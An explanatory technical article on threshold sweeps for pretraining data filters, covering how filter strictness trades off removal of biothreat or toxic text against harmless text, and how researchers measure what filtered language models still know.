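# Threshold sweeps of pretraining data filters and what the filtered models still know

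## How a filter threshold works and what a sweep varies

Pretraining data filtering removes unwanted text from a corpus before a developer trains a language model on it. The text may be abusive, or it may contain knowledge the developer doesn't want the model to have, such as details relevant to biological weapons. A program called a classifier scores each document, and the filter removes those that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold removes more of the unwanted text but also more harmless text that resembles it. A threshold sweep measures this trade-off by filtering one corpus at several thresholds, training an otherwise identical model on each version, and comparing the models' knowledge.

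### From corpus to score

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in making a language model. The model starts with random parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and works through a large body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it predicts the next token, and training adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more probable. Researchers call the average prediction error the loss. The model learns facts, including ones its developers may not want it to know, because knowing them lowers the loss.

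The corpus is too large to read by hand. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 410 million web documents, or 500 billion tokens. They then trained the models on another 50 billion tokens in an annealing phase, a short final stage of pretraining on a richer mix of data.

A document classifier is a trained model, usually far smaller than the one whose data it screens. Its makers train it on labelled examples of the text they want to remove, called target text, and of other text. It then gives each new document a score, normally between 0 and 1, for how likely the document is to contain target text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) applied a toxicity classifier to web text. That classifier had learned from online comments that human annotators had marked for profanity, insults,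 threats and attacks on identity.

Some documents are too long for a classifier to process at once. O'Brien and colleagues split these into chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold, so a long document has more chances to be removed than a short one.

The filter removes documents that score above the threshold and keeps those that score below it, so a lower threshold means a stricter filter.

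### The steps of a sweep

In a sweep, the classifier first scores the whole corpus once. Those scores can be reused, so filtering at each additional threshold takes almost no extra compute. Longpre and colleagues filtered their corpus at toxicity scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3.

Next, the researchers train a new model from scratch on each filtered version of the corpus, and one more on the unfiltered corpus for comparison. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained such pairs of filtered and unfiltered models in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Researchers train from scratch because methods for removing knowledge from a trained model are unreliable. They keep the architecture, training settings and, ideally, the amount of training the same for every model, so that only the filter differs.

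Finally, every model takes the same tests of target knowledge, near-neighbour knowledge (harmless knowledge close to the target, such as ordinary biology when the target is biothreats) and general ability on unrelated tasks. Plotting the results against the filter's strictness, or against each other, gives a knowledge curve.

Training takes far more computation than filtering. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their most computationally demanding filtering pipeline added 0.83% to the computation of a training run, which occupied 128 high-end processors for about five days. Each point on a knowledge curve requires its own training run, so researchers limit the number of points, the size of the models, or both. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters but ran their threshold sweep at 521 million. Repeated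 runs are also rare. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, a study of medical text, pretrained each model from a single random starting point. Without repeats, researchers cannot easily tell whether a small difference between neighbouring points comes from the filter or from chance.

### Recall, precision and what the filter leaves behind

Suppose a corpus of N documents contains T target documents, and the filter removes R documents, of which H really are target documents. Four quantities describe the result:

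- Recall is H/T, the share of target documents that the filter removes.
- Precision is H/R, the share of removed documents that really are on target.
- The filtering rate is R/N, the share of the corpus that goes.
- The residual target documents are the T − H that the filter misses and that the model therefore still trains on.

The following figures are invented. A corpus holds 1,000,000 documents, and 10,000 of them are on target.

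| Threshold (invented) | Target documents removed (recall) | Other documents removed | All documents removed (filtering rate) | Precision | Residual target documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,000 (60%) | 990 (0.1%) | 6,990 (0.7%) | 86% | 4,000 |
| Middle | 9,000 (90%) | 9,900 (1%) | 18,900 (1.9%) | 48% | 1,000 |
| Low | 9,900 (99%) | 79,200 (8%) | 89,100 (8.9%) | 11% | 100 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle removes 3,000 more target documents and 8,910 more harmless ones, or about three harmless documents for each extra target document. Lowering it from middle to low removes only 900 more target documents and 69,300 more harmless ones, or 77 for each. These harmless documents are the ones the classifier is most likely to confuse with target text, so the model will probably lose knowledge of closely related topics before it loses general ability.

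Precision falls quickly because target text is rare. At the middle threshold, the filter wrongly removes 1% of the 990,000 other documents. That is 9,900 documents, more than the 9,000 target documents it catches. If only 1,000 of the million documents were target documents, the same recall and error rate would give a precision of about 8%.

Precision therefore depends on the text as well as the filter, so a figure measured on a test set does not apply to a corpus. The list of suspicious keywords that O'Brien and colleagues compiled had a recall of 98% on both of their test sets, but its precision was 58% on one and 44% on the other. More than a third of the documents in the second set were target documents. The list flagged only 8.4% of documents in the pretraining corpus, so target text must be much scarcer there, and neither precision figure applies.

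Recall has a related weakness because T, the number of target documents, is known in an invented example but not in a real corpus. Researchers instead estimate recall from a labelled sample, and the labels may be wrong. Longpre and colleagues caution that "toxic" in their study describes a document that triggers the classifier, which may differ from what a human reader would find toxic.

The target documents a filter misses may matter more to what a model still knows than the ones it removes. A filter with 98% recall leaves twice as much target text in the corpus as one with 99% recall. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of missed text by training a 64-million-parameter model on simple stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target, and letting a known share of the Spanish text through. The model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly when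 even a few Spanish stories got through, which means it had begun to learn the language.

The setting favored learning, however, because Spanish was such a large part of the corpus that a 1% residue still came to roughly seven million tokens. A 1% residue of a rare topic would be far smaller, and the experiment cannot show how much a model would learn from it. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether they therefore need more extensive filtering.

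### Why thresholds from different classifiers do not compare

Chen and colleagues report their main result at a threshold of 0.939 for a filter on weapons-related text, while O'Brien and colleagues used 0.0105 for a filter on biothreat text. The two thresholds are on different scales, so we can't tell from them alone which filter is stricter. On a common scale, the filter with the lower threshold would be much stricter.

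If a classifier is calibrated, its scores have a fixed meaning: nine in ten of the documents scoring 0.9 are on target. Ordinary training does not guarantee calibration, especially when target text is common among the training examples and rare in the corpus. Classifiers also differ in how they spread their scores. Some score nearly every document close to 0 or 1, so a large change in the threshold changes the filter's decision on very few documents. When O'Brien and colleagues raised their threshold almost fifty-fold, from 0.0105 to 0.5, the share of annealing documents that the filter removed fell only from 4.96% to 2.02%.

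The share of documents removed at a given threshold also depends on the corpus. At the same threshold of 0.5, the same filter removed 0.94% of the ordinary pretraining documents, less than half the rate in the annealing mix, which contained more scientific text. Two classifiers can also remove quite different shares of the same corpus at the same threshold. Longpre and colleagues filtered C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, with their toxicity classifier and separately with a classifier for low-quality text. A threshold of 0.9 left 95% of the data with the toxicity classifier and 73% with the quality classifier.

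A common remedy is to choose the filtering rate first and derive the threshold from it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes scoring a sample of 100,000 documents and picking the threshold that keeps the desired percentage of tokens. *FineWeb2* (2025), which documents a multilingual training corpus, set thresholds separately for each language at removal rates of 5%, 10% and so on, and trained a model on 30 billion tokens at each rate. Rathi and Radford also set their thresholds by the share of tokens removed, from 3% to 50%, and Glarou and Jaggi removed the highest-scoring documents until these made up 20% of all tokens. Only the order of the scores then matters, so it makes no difference whether a classifier typically scores target text at 0.9 or 0.01.

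The filtering rate is a better common axis than the threshold, but it doesn't measure how well the classifier ranks documents. In the invented example, deleting 18,900 documents at random would give the same filtering rate as the middle threshold but catch only about 189 target documents instead of 9,000. The rate also doesn't account for how much target text the corpus originally contained. Removing 5% of a corpus may be excessive if the target makes up 0.1% of it, and is plainly too little if the target makes up 15%.

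Some studies count the documents a filter removes and others count the tokens, so the unit also needs checking. In C4, the documents that Longpre and colleagues' classifier rated highly toxic were about two and a half times as long as average, so a toxicity filter that removes 5% of documents could remove well over 5% of the text.

### What to do about the lost text

A stricter filter leaves less text to train on. The loss is trivial at a filtering rate of 1% but serious at 50%, and earlier cleaning has often already reduced the supply of text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that common filters left between 13% and about 50% of its pool of web text. If researchers ignore this loss, a sweep varies both the content and the size of the corpus. They can respond in three ways, and each changes what the resulting curve means.

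The simplest option after filtering is to train on the smaller corpus, as Longpre and colleagues did. At their strictest toxicity threshold, 61% of C4 remained. Performance on question-answering tasks mostly declined as the filter tightened, and they acknowledge that the shrinking corpus may be the reason. Size may not be the whole explanation, because their strictest quality filter left only 46% of C4, yet average performance was slightly above the unfiltered model's. But a curve from this design cannot by itself separate the effect of removing toxic text from the effect of training on less text.

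A second option is to keep the amount of training fixed by training on the remaining text for more than one pass. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more than one pass, so that every model processed 550 billion tokens. Low filtering rates require little repetition. Assuming documents of equal length, the low threshold in the invented example would require about 1.1 passes to match one pass over the full corpus. A filter that removed half the text would require two.

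Repetition also gives the filtered model extra training on everything except the target. Shilov and colleagues saw this when they removed biology articles from Wikipedia and trained for the same number of steps on what was left. Their filtered models finished with a lower loss on general topics than the unfiltered one. Under this design, a flat curve for general ability may hide a small harm from filtering that the extra training has offset.

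The third option is to refill the corpus from a larger pool, as Chen and colleagues did to give their filtered and unfiltered datasets the same number of examples. This is easy with small models, which need little text. Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, with about one billion parameters, was trained on some 20 billion tokens, a small fraction of the educational web corpus they drew from. A developer who already trains on nearly all the suitable text available may have no larger pool to use.

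Replacing the removed documents keeps the corpus the same size but changes its mix of subjects. If the replacements are drawn at random from the web, the share of ordinary biology shrinks as a biothreat filter tightens, because the filter wrongly removes some biology and most of the replacements are about other subjects. To keep the amount of scientific text about the same in one version of their annealing data, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with ones that contained suspicious keywords but that the classifier had cleared. Comparing the resulting model with the unfiltered one measures the effect of swapping target text for harmless text on related subjects, which may differ from the effect of deleting the target text without replacing it.

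## Measuring what a filtered model still knows

The vertical axis of a knowledge curve shows how much each model in a sweep knows. Researchers cannot measure this directly, so for filters meant to remove knowledge, they usually use either the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions or its loss on text it did not train on. Both measures can mislead, and two reasonable tests can rank the same filtered models differently.

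### WMDP-Bio and proxy knowledge

WMDP-Bio is a public test of biology knowledge and one of three parts of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions (*ICCU*, 2026), which cover subjects such as virology, viral vectors and the history of biological weapons. Researchers show the model each question with four lettered answers and count the letter the model gives the highest probability as its choice. Random guessing therefore scores 25%.

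A public test cannot safely contain the knowledge that a biothreat filter is meant to remove. Li and colleagues therefore collected questions about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, and dropped any that experts considered sensitive. They used 122 of the dropped biology questions as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning (removing knowledge from an already trained model). This is decent evidence that scores on the public questions predict scores on the more hazardous ones, although it comes from only two models and one unlearning method.

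Even a perfect proxy for hazardous knowledge would not measure the ability to cause harm. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but that one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the necessary sequence of steps. O'Brien and colleagues add that real misuse may depend on other abilities, such as interpreting images and using software tools, which the questions don't test.

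### Shortcuts in the questions

A model can also do well on WMDP-Bio without knowing the biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. When they showed three models only the answer choices, without the questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Memorization is unlikely to explain Llama 3.3 70B's score, because the model's training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before the benchmark came out.

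All three models picked the right answer to the same 405 questions, or 32% of the test. Three models guessing independently at random would all be right on about 20. O'Brien and colleagues set these shortcut questions aside and called the other 868 the robust subset. They then compared an unfiltered model with two filtered ones. Their strong filter removes every document that contains at least two suspicious keywords. Their weak filter does the same in the main part of pretraining, but in the annealing phase it removes only those that a classifier also flags.

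| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

The raw scores in the first column overstate what the filtered models still know. They are 15 to 16 points above chance, but scores on the robust questions are only 9 to 10 points above it. The strongly filtered model has a lower raw score than the weakly filtered one but a higher score on the robust questions, so the strong filter's apparent advantage in removing knowledge comes entirely from questions that models can answer without reading them.

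The reversed order isn't reliable either, and the two filters are best treated as tied on this test. The 0.81-point gap is seven questions out of 868, and a score near 34% on that many questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Another table in the same paper gives the strong filter's robust score as 35.37%.

The shortcut questions do measure some knowledge. Filtering lowered scores on them by 17 to 24 points, about twice as much as on the robust questions, which would be odd if superficial cues were enough to answer them. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, offers an explanation. Given the choices of a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine, a model might pick the can just because it is the only drink. Or it might notice that the other three don't degrade, infer that the question is about recycling, and pick the can for that reason.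 *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined models' written reasoning when they saw only the choices, and found mostly legitimate strategies like the second one on MMLU, a widely used test of 57 academic and professional subjects. Discarding all 405 questions therefore probably discards some evidence of biology knowledge.

The robust subset also contains shortcuts. Subtracting the 405 questions that all three models got right from their overall scores leaves between 27% and 34% correct on the other 868, still without seeing the questions. The filtered models score about 34% on the same questions, no better than Llama 3.3 70B does without seeing them, so their scores are weak evidence that much target knowledge remains.

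In a cloze test, the model can't compare the answers because the prompt contains only the question. Researchers compute the probability the model gives to each of the four answers as a continuation. Each extra word lowers an answer's total probability, so they average over the answer's length before comparing. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 questions that make no sense without the list of choices, such as those with "both A and C" as an option, and kept 1,076. On these the unfiltered model scored 36.34%, and both filtered models were within two points of chance.

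The cloze format compresses differences between models. Gemma-3 4B, a small open model from Google, beat the unfiltered model by 8 points on the full test and by 9 on the robust subset, but scored slightly below it on the cloze version, at 36.15%. The best of the six other open models that O'Brien and colleagues tested reached only 49.81%. A model that scores at chance on the cloze version does not favor the right wording unprompted. It might still recognize the right answer in a list, so the two formats together are more informative than either alone.

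### Familiarity with the test format

A filter might lower a model's score for a reason unrelated to biology. If the filter also removes exam-style documents, the model will have trained on fewer multiple-choice questions.

To check whether the filtered model was merely unfamiliar with the multiple-choice format, O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model extra training on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from the training portion of MMLU. They first ran these documents through their keyword list so that the extra training would not teach the missing biology. Both models improved by about 2 points on the robust questions, from 43.55% to 45.62% without the filter and from 33.87% to 35.83% with it, so the gap stayed at almost 10 points. If unfamiliarity with the format had caused the gap, the filtered model should have gained more than the unfiltered one.

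The most likely reason is that both models had already trained extensively on multiple-choice formats. Their annealing data included 8.43 billion tokens from Flan, a collection of instructions and exercises that contains many such formats. A sweep of models trained without such data would need its own control.

### Loss on held-out text

Multiple-choice tests can show the effect of filtering only if the unfiltered model clearly beats chance. Rathi and Radford found that below 1.8 billion parameters, even their unfiltered models were too weak on medical exams to show whether filtering had any effect. For small models, researchers therefore measure loss on held-out text instead. The text covers a known subject, and no model in the sweep trained on it. A higher loss on medical articles, for instance, suggests that a model knows less medicine.

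Loss is more sensitive than accuracy because it changes even when the model's chosen answer does not. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 5% and a wrong word 30%, while a better model gives them 20% and 30%. Both models would choose the wrong word, so their accuracy is the same. But the loss on the correct word, the negative natural logarithm of its probability, falls from 3.0 to 1.6. Glarou and Jaggi also apply this idea to exam questions by measuring the loss on the text of the correct answer. This loss still varies between small models whose accuracy is near chance.

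However, loss depends on a model's familiarity with vocabulary and style as well as its knowledge. A model that has rarely seen the vocabulary or style of medical articles will predict them badly, even if it has learned the facts in them. The problem is worse for methods that stop a model from learning to produce particular words. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss somewhat favors one of their methods for this reason, and they also test their largest models on exam questions and free-form answers. Shilov and colleagues tried to correct for the effect by training a simple adjustment to the models' word probabilities before measuring the loss, so that a model that gave all biology terms a very low probability would not be scored as lacking knowledge for that reason alone.

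A few extremely surprising words could also raise the average loss while the rest remained easy to predict. Shilov and colleagues plotted the loss word by word for the model they had trained with their own alternative to filtering, and found that it had risen moderately across many words rather than sharply on a few. They still caution that loss may not reflect how well a model performs a task. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* makes the same point about pretraining loss in general.

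### From loss to compute slowdown

It is hard to judge whether an increase in loss from 2.0 to 2.5 is large. Compute slowdown puts the increase into more familiar units by asking how much less computation an unfiltered model would have needed to do equally badly. Rathi and Radford calculate it as follows:

1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes and measure each one's loss on target text.
2. Plot loss against training compute with both axes on a logarithmic scale. The points fall close to a straight line, because loss tends to shrink by a constant proportion each time compute is multiplied by ten.
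3. Measure the filtered model's loss on the same text.
4. Find the point on the line with that loss, and read off the compute.
5. Compare this with the compute that the filtered model actually used.

In the following invented example, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the unfiltered model's loss by 20%.

| Training compute (invented units) | Unfiltered model's loss on target text |
|---|---|
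| 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.20 |
| 100 | 2.56 |
| 1,000 | 2.05 |

A filtered model trained with 1,000 units has a loss of 3.20 on the target text. An unfiltered model reaches the same loss with 10 units, so the slowdown is 1,000 / 10, or 100-fold.

The line has the formula L = k × C^(−α), where L is the loss, C is the compute, and k and α are constants fitted to the unfiltered models. For a filtered and an unfiltered model trained with the same compute, the slowdown is therefore (filtered loss / unfiltered loss)^(1/α). In the example, α is about 0.097, so the exponent 1/α is about 10. A filtered model whose loss is 10% higher than the unfiltered model's would have a slowdown of about 2.7, and a 1% error in the measured loss would change the slowdown by about 11%.

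Slowdown estimates may also lie outside the range of the data. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and increased the training text in proportion to model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. The largest model used about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. Estimating a slowdown greater than that requires extending the line below the smallest unfiltered model, where nobody has checked that it stays straight.

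Compute slowdown applies to training from scratch on ordinary text. Someone who tampers with a finished model can build on its existing knowledge and train only on the target, so compute slowdown does not indicate how much retraining would restore the missing knowledge.

### Near-neighbour tests

A broad test of general ability can miss damage to subjects close to the target. In the unlearning experiment by Li and colleagues, the method cut one model's WMDP-Bio score from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its overall MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The model's score on MMLU's virology questions also fell sharply, but this hardly affected the average because virology is only one of 57 subjects.

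Filtering produces the same pattern. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, removing biology articles raised the model's loss on medicine, chemistry and the environment, even as its general loss fell. Classifier errors don't fully explain the increase. Medicine builds on biology, so even a filter that removed exactly the right articles would make a model somewhat worse at medicine. A near-neighbour test measures the combined effect of wrongly removing text and losing knowledge that the two subjects share.

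Researchers must decide which topics count as target knowledge, and their choices differ. O'Brien and colleagues use MMLU's high-school and college biology questions to test knowledge close to the target, but leave out the virology questions because they overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. Rathi and Radford, whose target is medicine, count the virology questions as target knowledge. A lower virology score would be a success in their study, but in a study of biothreats it could be either a success or a side effect.

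### When the filter also labels the test

Held-out text also needs labels, and the easiest way to get them is to reuse the classifier that filtered the training data. This makes the test circular. If the classifier misses a certain kind of medical document, such as patients' forum posts, those posts stay in the training data but are left out of the medical test, so the test doesn't measure what the model learned from them. The test also hides the opposite error. If the classifier mislabels veterinary articles as human medicine, the filter removes them and the test counts the model's resulting ignorance as a success.

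Glarou and Jaggi use one classifier both to filter the training data and to build their tests. Their medical test consists of documents that score as high as the top 5% of the corpus, and their general test consists of documents that would survive the removal of the top 20%. Neither test includes documents between these cut-offs, although the filter removes them and they are the most likely to include harmless text. To compensate, they also measure loss on PubMed and bioRxiv, collections of medical and biology papers labelled by where they appeared. Rathi and Radford start from similar collections but delete off-topic words with the labelling method they used to train their filter, so their test still depends partly on that method. Shilov and colleagues use Wikipedia's topic classifier for both training and test articles.

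Questions written by experts avoid this kind of circularity, but a filter can still be fitted to the test. O'Brien and colleagues built their keyword list from a collection of papers that includes the ones behind the WMDP-Bio questions, so the list was unusually well matched to what the test covers. A developer who filters for a threat without such a collection should expect a smaller drop in the relevant knowledge.

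## Toxic text removed at several toxicity scores

In two early sweeps, published in 2021 and 2023, researchers removed abusive text from the web pages used to train small language models. They mainly wanted to change how the models write, since a model trained on less abuse should produce less of it. They also measured side effects, such as worse predictions of ordinary text, worse answers to questions and a weaker ability to recognize abuse.

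### The Perspective score

Both teams scored documents with Perspective API, an online service that rates how toxic a text is. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 and never charged for it, and many publishers used it to moderate comments. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) counts 29 papers that used the API to filter training data for language models.

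Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The score measures the classifier's confidence that a comment is toxic, not the severity of the toxicity. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) points out that a text scoring 0.7 need not be more offensive than one scoring 0.5.

A toxicity score can also overstate the chance that text from the web is toxic. Welbl and colleagues describe the scores as calibrated, but Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalized them on a dataset that was half toxic. Suppose a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity in that dataset, or odds of 7 to 3. If only 1% of a web corpus is toxic (an invented figure), the odds before scoring are 1 to 99 instead of even. The same score then implies odds of 7 to 297, or a chance of about 2%.

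The service also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation, so a web page submitted whole is scored on its opening sentences. Jigsaw retrained the classifier without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which nearly halved the number labelled toxic. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore remove different text depending on the version of the classifier.

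Researchers can repeat the sweeps with the same classifier only until December 31, 2026, when the service ends, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### Three strict thresholds in 2021

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They removed documents with toxicity scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These thresholds are far below the 0.7 to 0.9 advisable for moderating comments, so the filters also removed many documents whose classification was uncertain. Every model trained for 300,000 steps, so documents in the smaller corpora were repeated more often, but the team saw no sign of overfitting.

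The test for toxic output uses RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence openings from the web. The model generates 25 short continuations of each opening, and Perspective scores them for toxicity. The table gives the share of openings for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5. It also gives the loss on held-out C4 documents with low toxicity scores (below 0.1) and on those with high scores (0.5 or more), and the accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word from the wider context.

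| Threshold | Documents kept | Toxic output after toxic openings | Toxic output after harmless openings | Loss on low-scoring text | Loss on high-scoring text | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 87% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 50.1% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 43.9% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 34.9% |

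The mildest filter, with a threshold of 0.2, brought most of the benefit. It accounts for 16 of the 27 points by which toxic output fell after harmless prompts, and for more than half of the rise in loss on toxic text. The strictest filter, with a threshold of 0.05, did most of the damage. Loss on ordinary text hardly changed until that threshold, when it rose by 0.15. LAMBADA accuracy started to fall earlier, but the last step alone lowered it by 9 points. Welbl and colleagues compare the strictest model's overall loss to that of an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters, about a third of the size. The strictest model did worse on LAMBADA than that smaller model, which scored 41.9%.

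The model trained with the strictest filter still produced toxic text after 41% of the toxic openings. Filtering the output worked better. The team had the unfiltered model write up to four continuations and returned the first one that passed a separate classifier, or the least toxic if none passed. This cut toxic output to 31% after toxic openings and 5% after harmless ones, without retraining the model. Combining output filtering with the strictest training filter reduced these figures to 8% and 1%.

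Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to select the training text and to score the results, so the models might have learned only to avoid whatever Perspective flags. They therefore also asked people to judge 300 continuations for each method, with at least three raters per continuation. Average human ratings broadly agreed with Perspective's scores, so the models had in fact become less toxic.

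The raters disagreed with Perspective mainly on continuations that scored above 0.75, where they found far fewer toxic ones than expected from the scores. The gap grew with the strength of the intervention, and after the strongest interventions most of these continuations were false alarms. Once a model seldom writes abuse, harmless text that the classifier misjudges makes up more of what it flags, just as a filter's precision falls when its target is rare. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's flagged continuations and in 30.2% of the strictest model's. A member of the team read 50 continuations and judged about a third to be toxic, a third harmless and a third unclear.

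Beyond a certain point, then, a lower toxicity score may no longer mean less toxic text. Hartmann and colleagues criticize this kind of circular testing, which was still in use four years later. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) compares its method with a toxicity filter whose classifier is also used for evaluation, and describes this as the best case for the filter.

### The uneven cost to minority groups

Perspective's errors affect some groups more than others. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Welbl and colleagues found that 27.9% of tweets in African-American English scored above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in the English associated with white Americans. A filter with a strict threshold will therefore remove a larger share of African-American English, which already makes up only about 0.07% of the documents in C4.

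The team compared each filtered model's loss with the unfiltered model's on the same text to see whether this affected the models. The unfiltered model's loss was already higher on African-American tweets (5.53) than on the others (4.77), and filtering widened the gap. Filtering also created new gaps. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well (3.412 and 3.414), but the filtered models did worse on the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it.

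A filter can do large harm while raising a model's loss only slightly. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts at least a share ε of a model's texts, it can raise the loss on a text of n tokens by at most −ln(ε)/n per token. A filter that rejected 99% of the model's texts would add at most 0.046 per token to the loss on a 100-token text, even if it blocked nearly every mention of a particular group. Welbl and colleagues warn that similar concerns apply to filtering training data.

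Perspective's bias also distorts measurements of how well detoxification works for different groups. With tweets as prompts, the strictest filter cut toxic output, as scored by Perspective, from 72% to 22% for African-American English and from 59% to 14% for white-aligned English. Human raters saw no clear difference between the dialects before or after filtering, so part of the remaining gap may come from the classifier.

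Later work confirms that filters affect groups unequally, though the pattern depends on the filter. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on web sentences that name people listed in Wikidata, a public database. A common list of obscene words removed 4.2% of the sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men. Perspective removed between 0.11% and 0.13% in every group. This suggests that Perspective treats the groups similarly when people are named, but it removed too few sentences to show what a strict threshold would do. The test also doesn't cover dialect, where Welbl and colleagues found one of the clearest problems.

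### Five thresholds in 2023

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters to compare many choices about pretraining data, including toxicity filtering. They tested five toxicity thresholds, removing the documents that scored above each one. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents (those scoring below 0.06), and a word-list filter, which removed every document containing a word from a list of obscenities.

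The 2023 thresholds look milder than those of 2021 but removed more. At 0.7, the 2023 filter kept 86% of C4, about as much as the 2021 filter had kept at 0.2. The main reason is probably that Welbl and colleagues used the standard version of C4, which had already been through the word-list filter. Longpre and colleagues started from a version that had not, and the list alone removes 21% of it. The list cannot explain the whole difference, because even if everything it catches scored above 0.5, about 3.6% of the remaining text would still score that high, compared with 0.6% of documents in the 2021 corpus. Some of the difference may also come from retraining of the classifier, and some from measuring the corpus by documents in one study and by amount of text in the other.

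The team tested each model in three ways:

- For question answering, they trained the models further on one set of questions and tested them on 27 others, from subjects such as biomedicine and common sense.
- For recognizing toxicity, they trained the models to classify text from three collections of offensive or hateful language. The measure is how often a model ranks a toxic example above a harmless one.
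- For producing toxicity, they used RealToxicityPrompts and a set of openings about gender, race and religion, again with Perspective as the judge.

The results for C4 follow, as average percentage changes from the unfiltered model.

| Filter | Data kept | Question answering | Recognizing toxicity | Producing toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (removes scores below 0.06) | 92% | +1.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |
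| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| Word list | 79% | not given | −1.8 | −25.6 |

At the strictest threshold, the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 85% to 55% for toxic openings and from 42% to 20% for harmless ones. The performance losses look small by comparison, but most developers would care about losing 2.7% on question answering across many subjects.

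The word list removed 21% of the data and cut toxic output by 26%. The classifier, at a threshold of 0.7, cut toxic output by nearly the same amount while removing only 14% of the data. However, the comparison favors the classifier because it used Perspective, which also scored the output.

The sharp drop in recognition at 0.3 comes almost entirely from DynaHate, a collection of hateful text that people wrote to fool classifiers. Scores on two rounds of its examples fell by 7 and 9 points, while the strictest model lost less than 2 points on the other two collections. Longpre and colleagues repeated the sweep on the Pile, a corpus drawn from 22 sources, where a threshold of 0.3 kept a similar share of the data, 60%. Recognition fell by only 2.7% and toxic output by 31%. The direction is the same on both corpora, but the steep drop at 0.3 on C4 may be partly due to chance.

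Each model was trained only once, but the study reports different scores for the unfiltered C4 model in its toxicity and quality-filter results, which indicates how much scores can vary by chance. On Social Bias Frames, one of the three collections, the model scores 91.2 in one set of results and 93.1 in the other. That gap is as large as the whole decline on this collection across the toxicity sweep. The average over all the recognition tests differs by only about 0.1 points between the two sets, so it is a better guide than any single test. Differences of half a percent between neighbouring thresholds are still too small to interpret.

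### Lost data or lost content

The smaller corpus may account for some of the decline in question answering. Longpre and colleagues list the same training length, about 185 billion tokens, for all their large models, so a smaller corpus apparently meant more repetition and less variety.

The paper also tests a quality filter, which uses a classifier that Google had built for its PaLM and GLaM models. The classifier compares each page with Wikipedia, books and selected websites, and scores it from 0 (high quality) to 1 (low quality). Removing the worst-scoring pages improved question answering at every threshold.

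| Quality threshold | Data kept | Question answering | Recognizing toxicity | Producing toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.975 | 91% | +2.5 | −0.1 | +7.3 |
| 0.95 | 84% | +1.0 | +1.1 | +10.4 |
| 0.9 | 73% | +1.2 | +1.2 | +11.1 |
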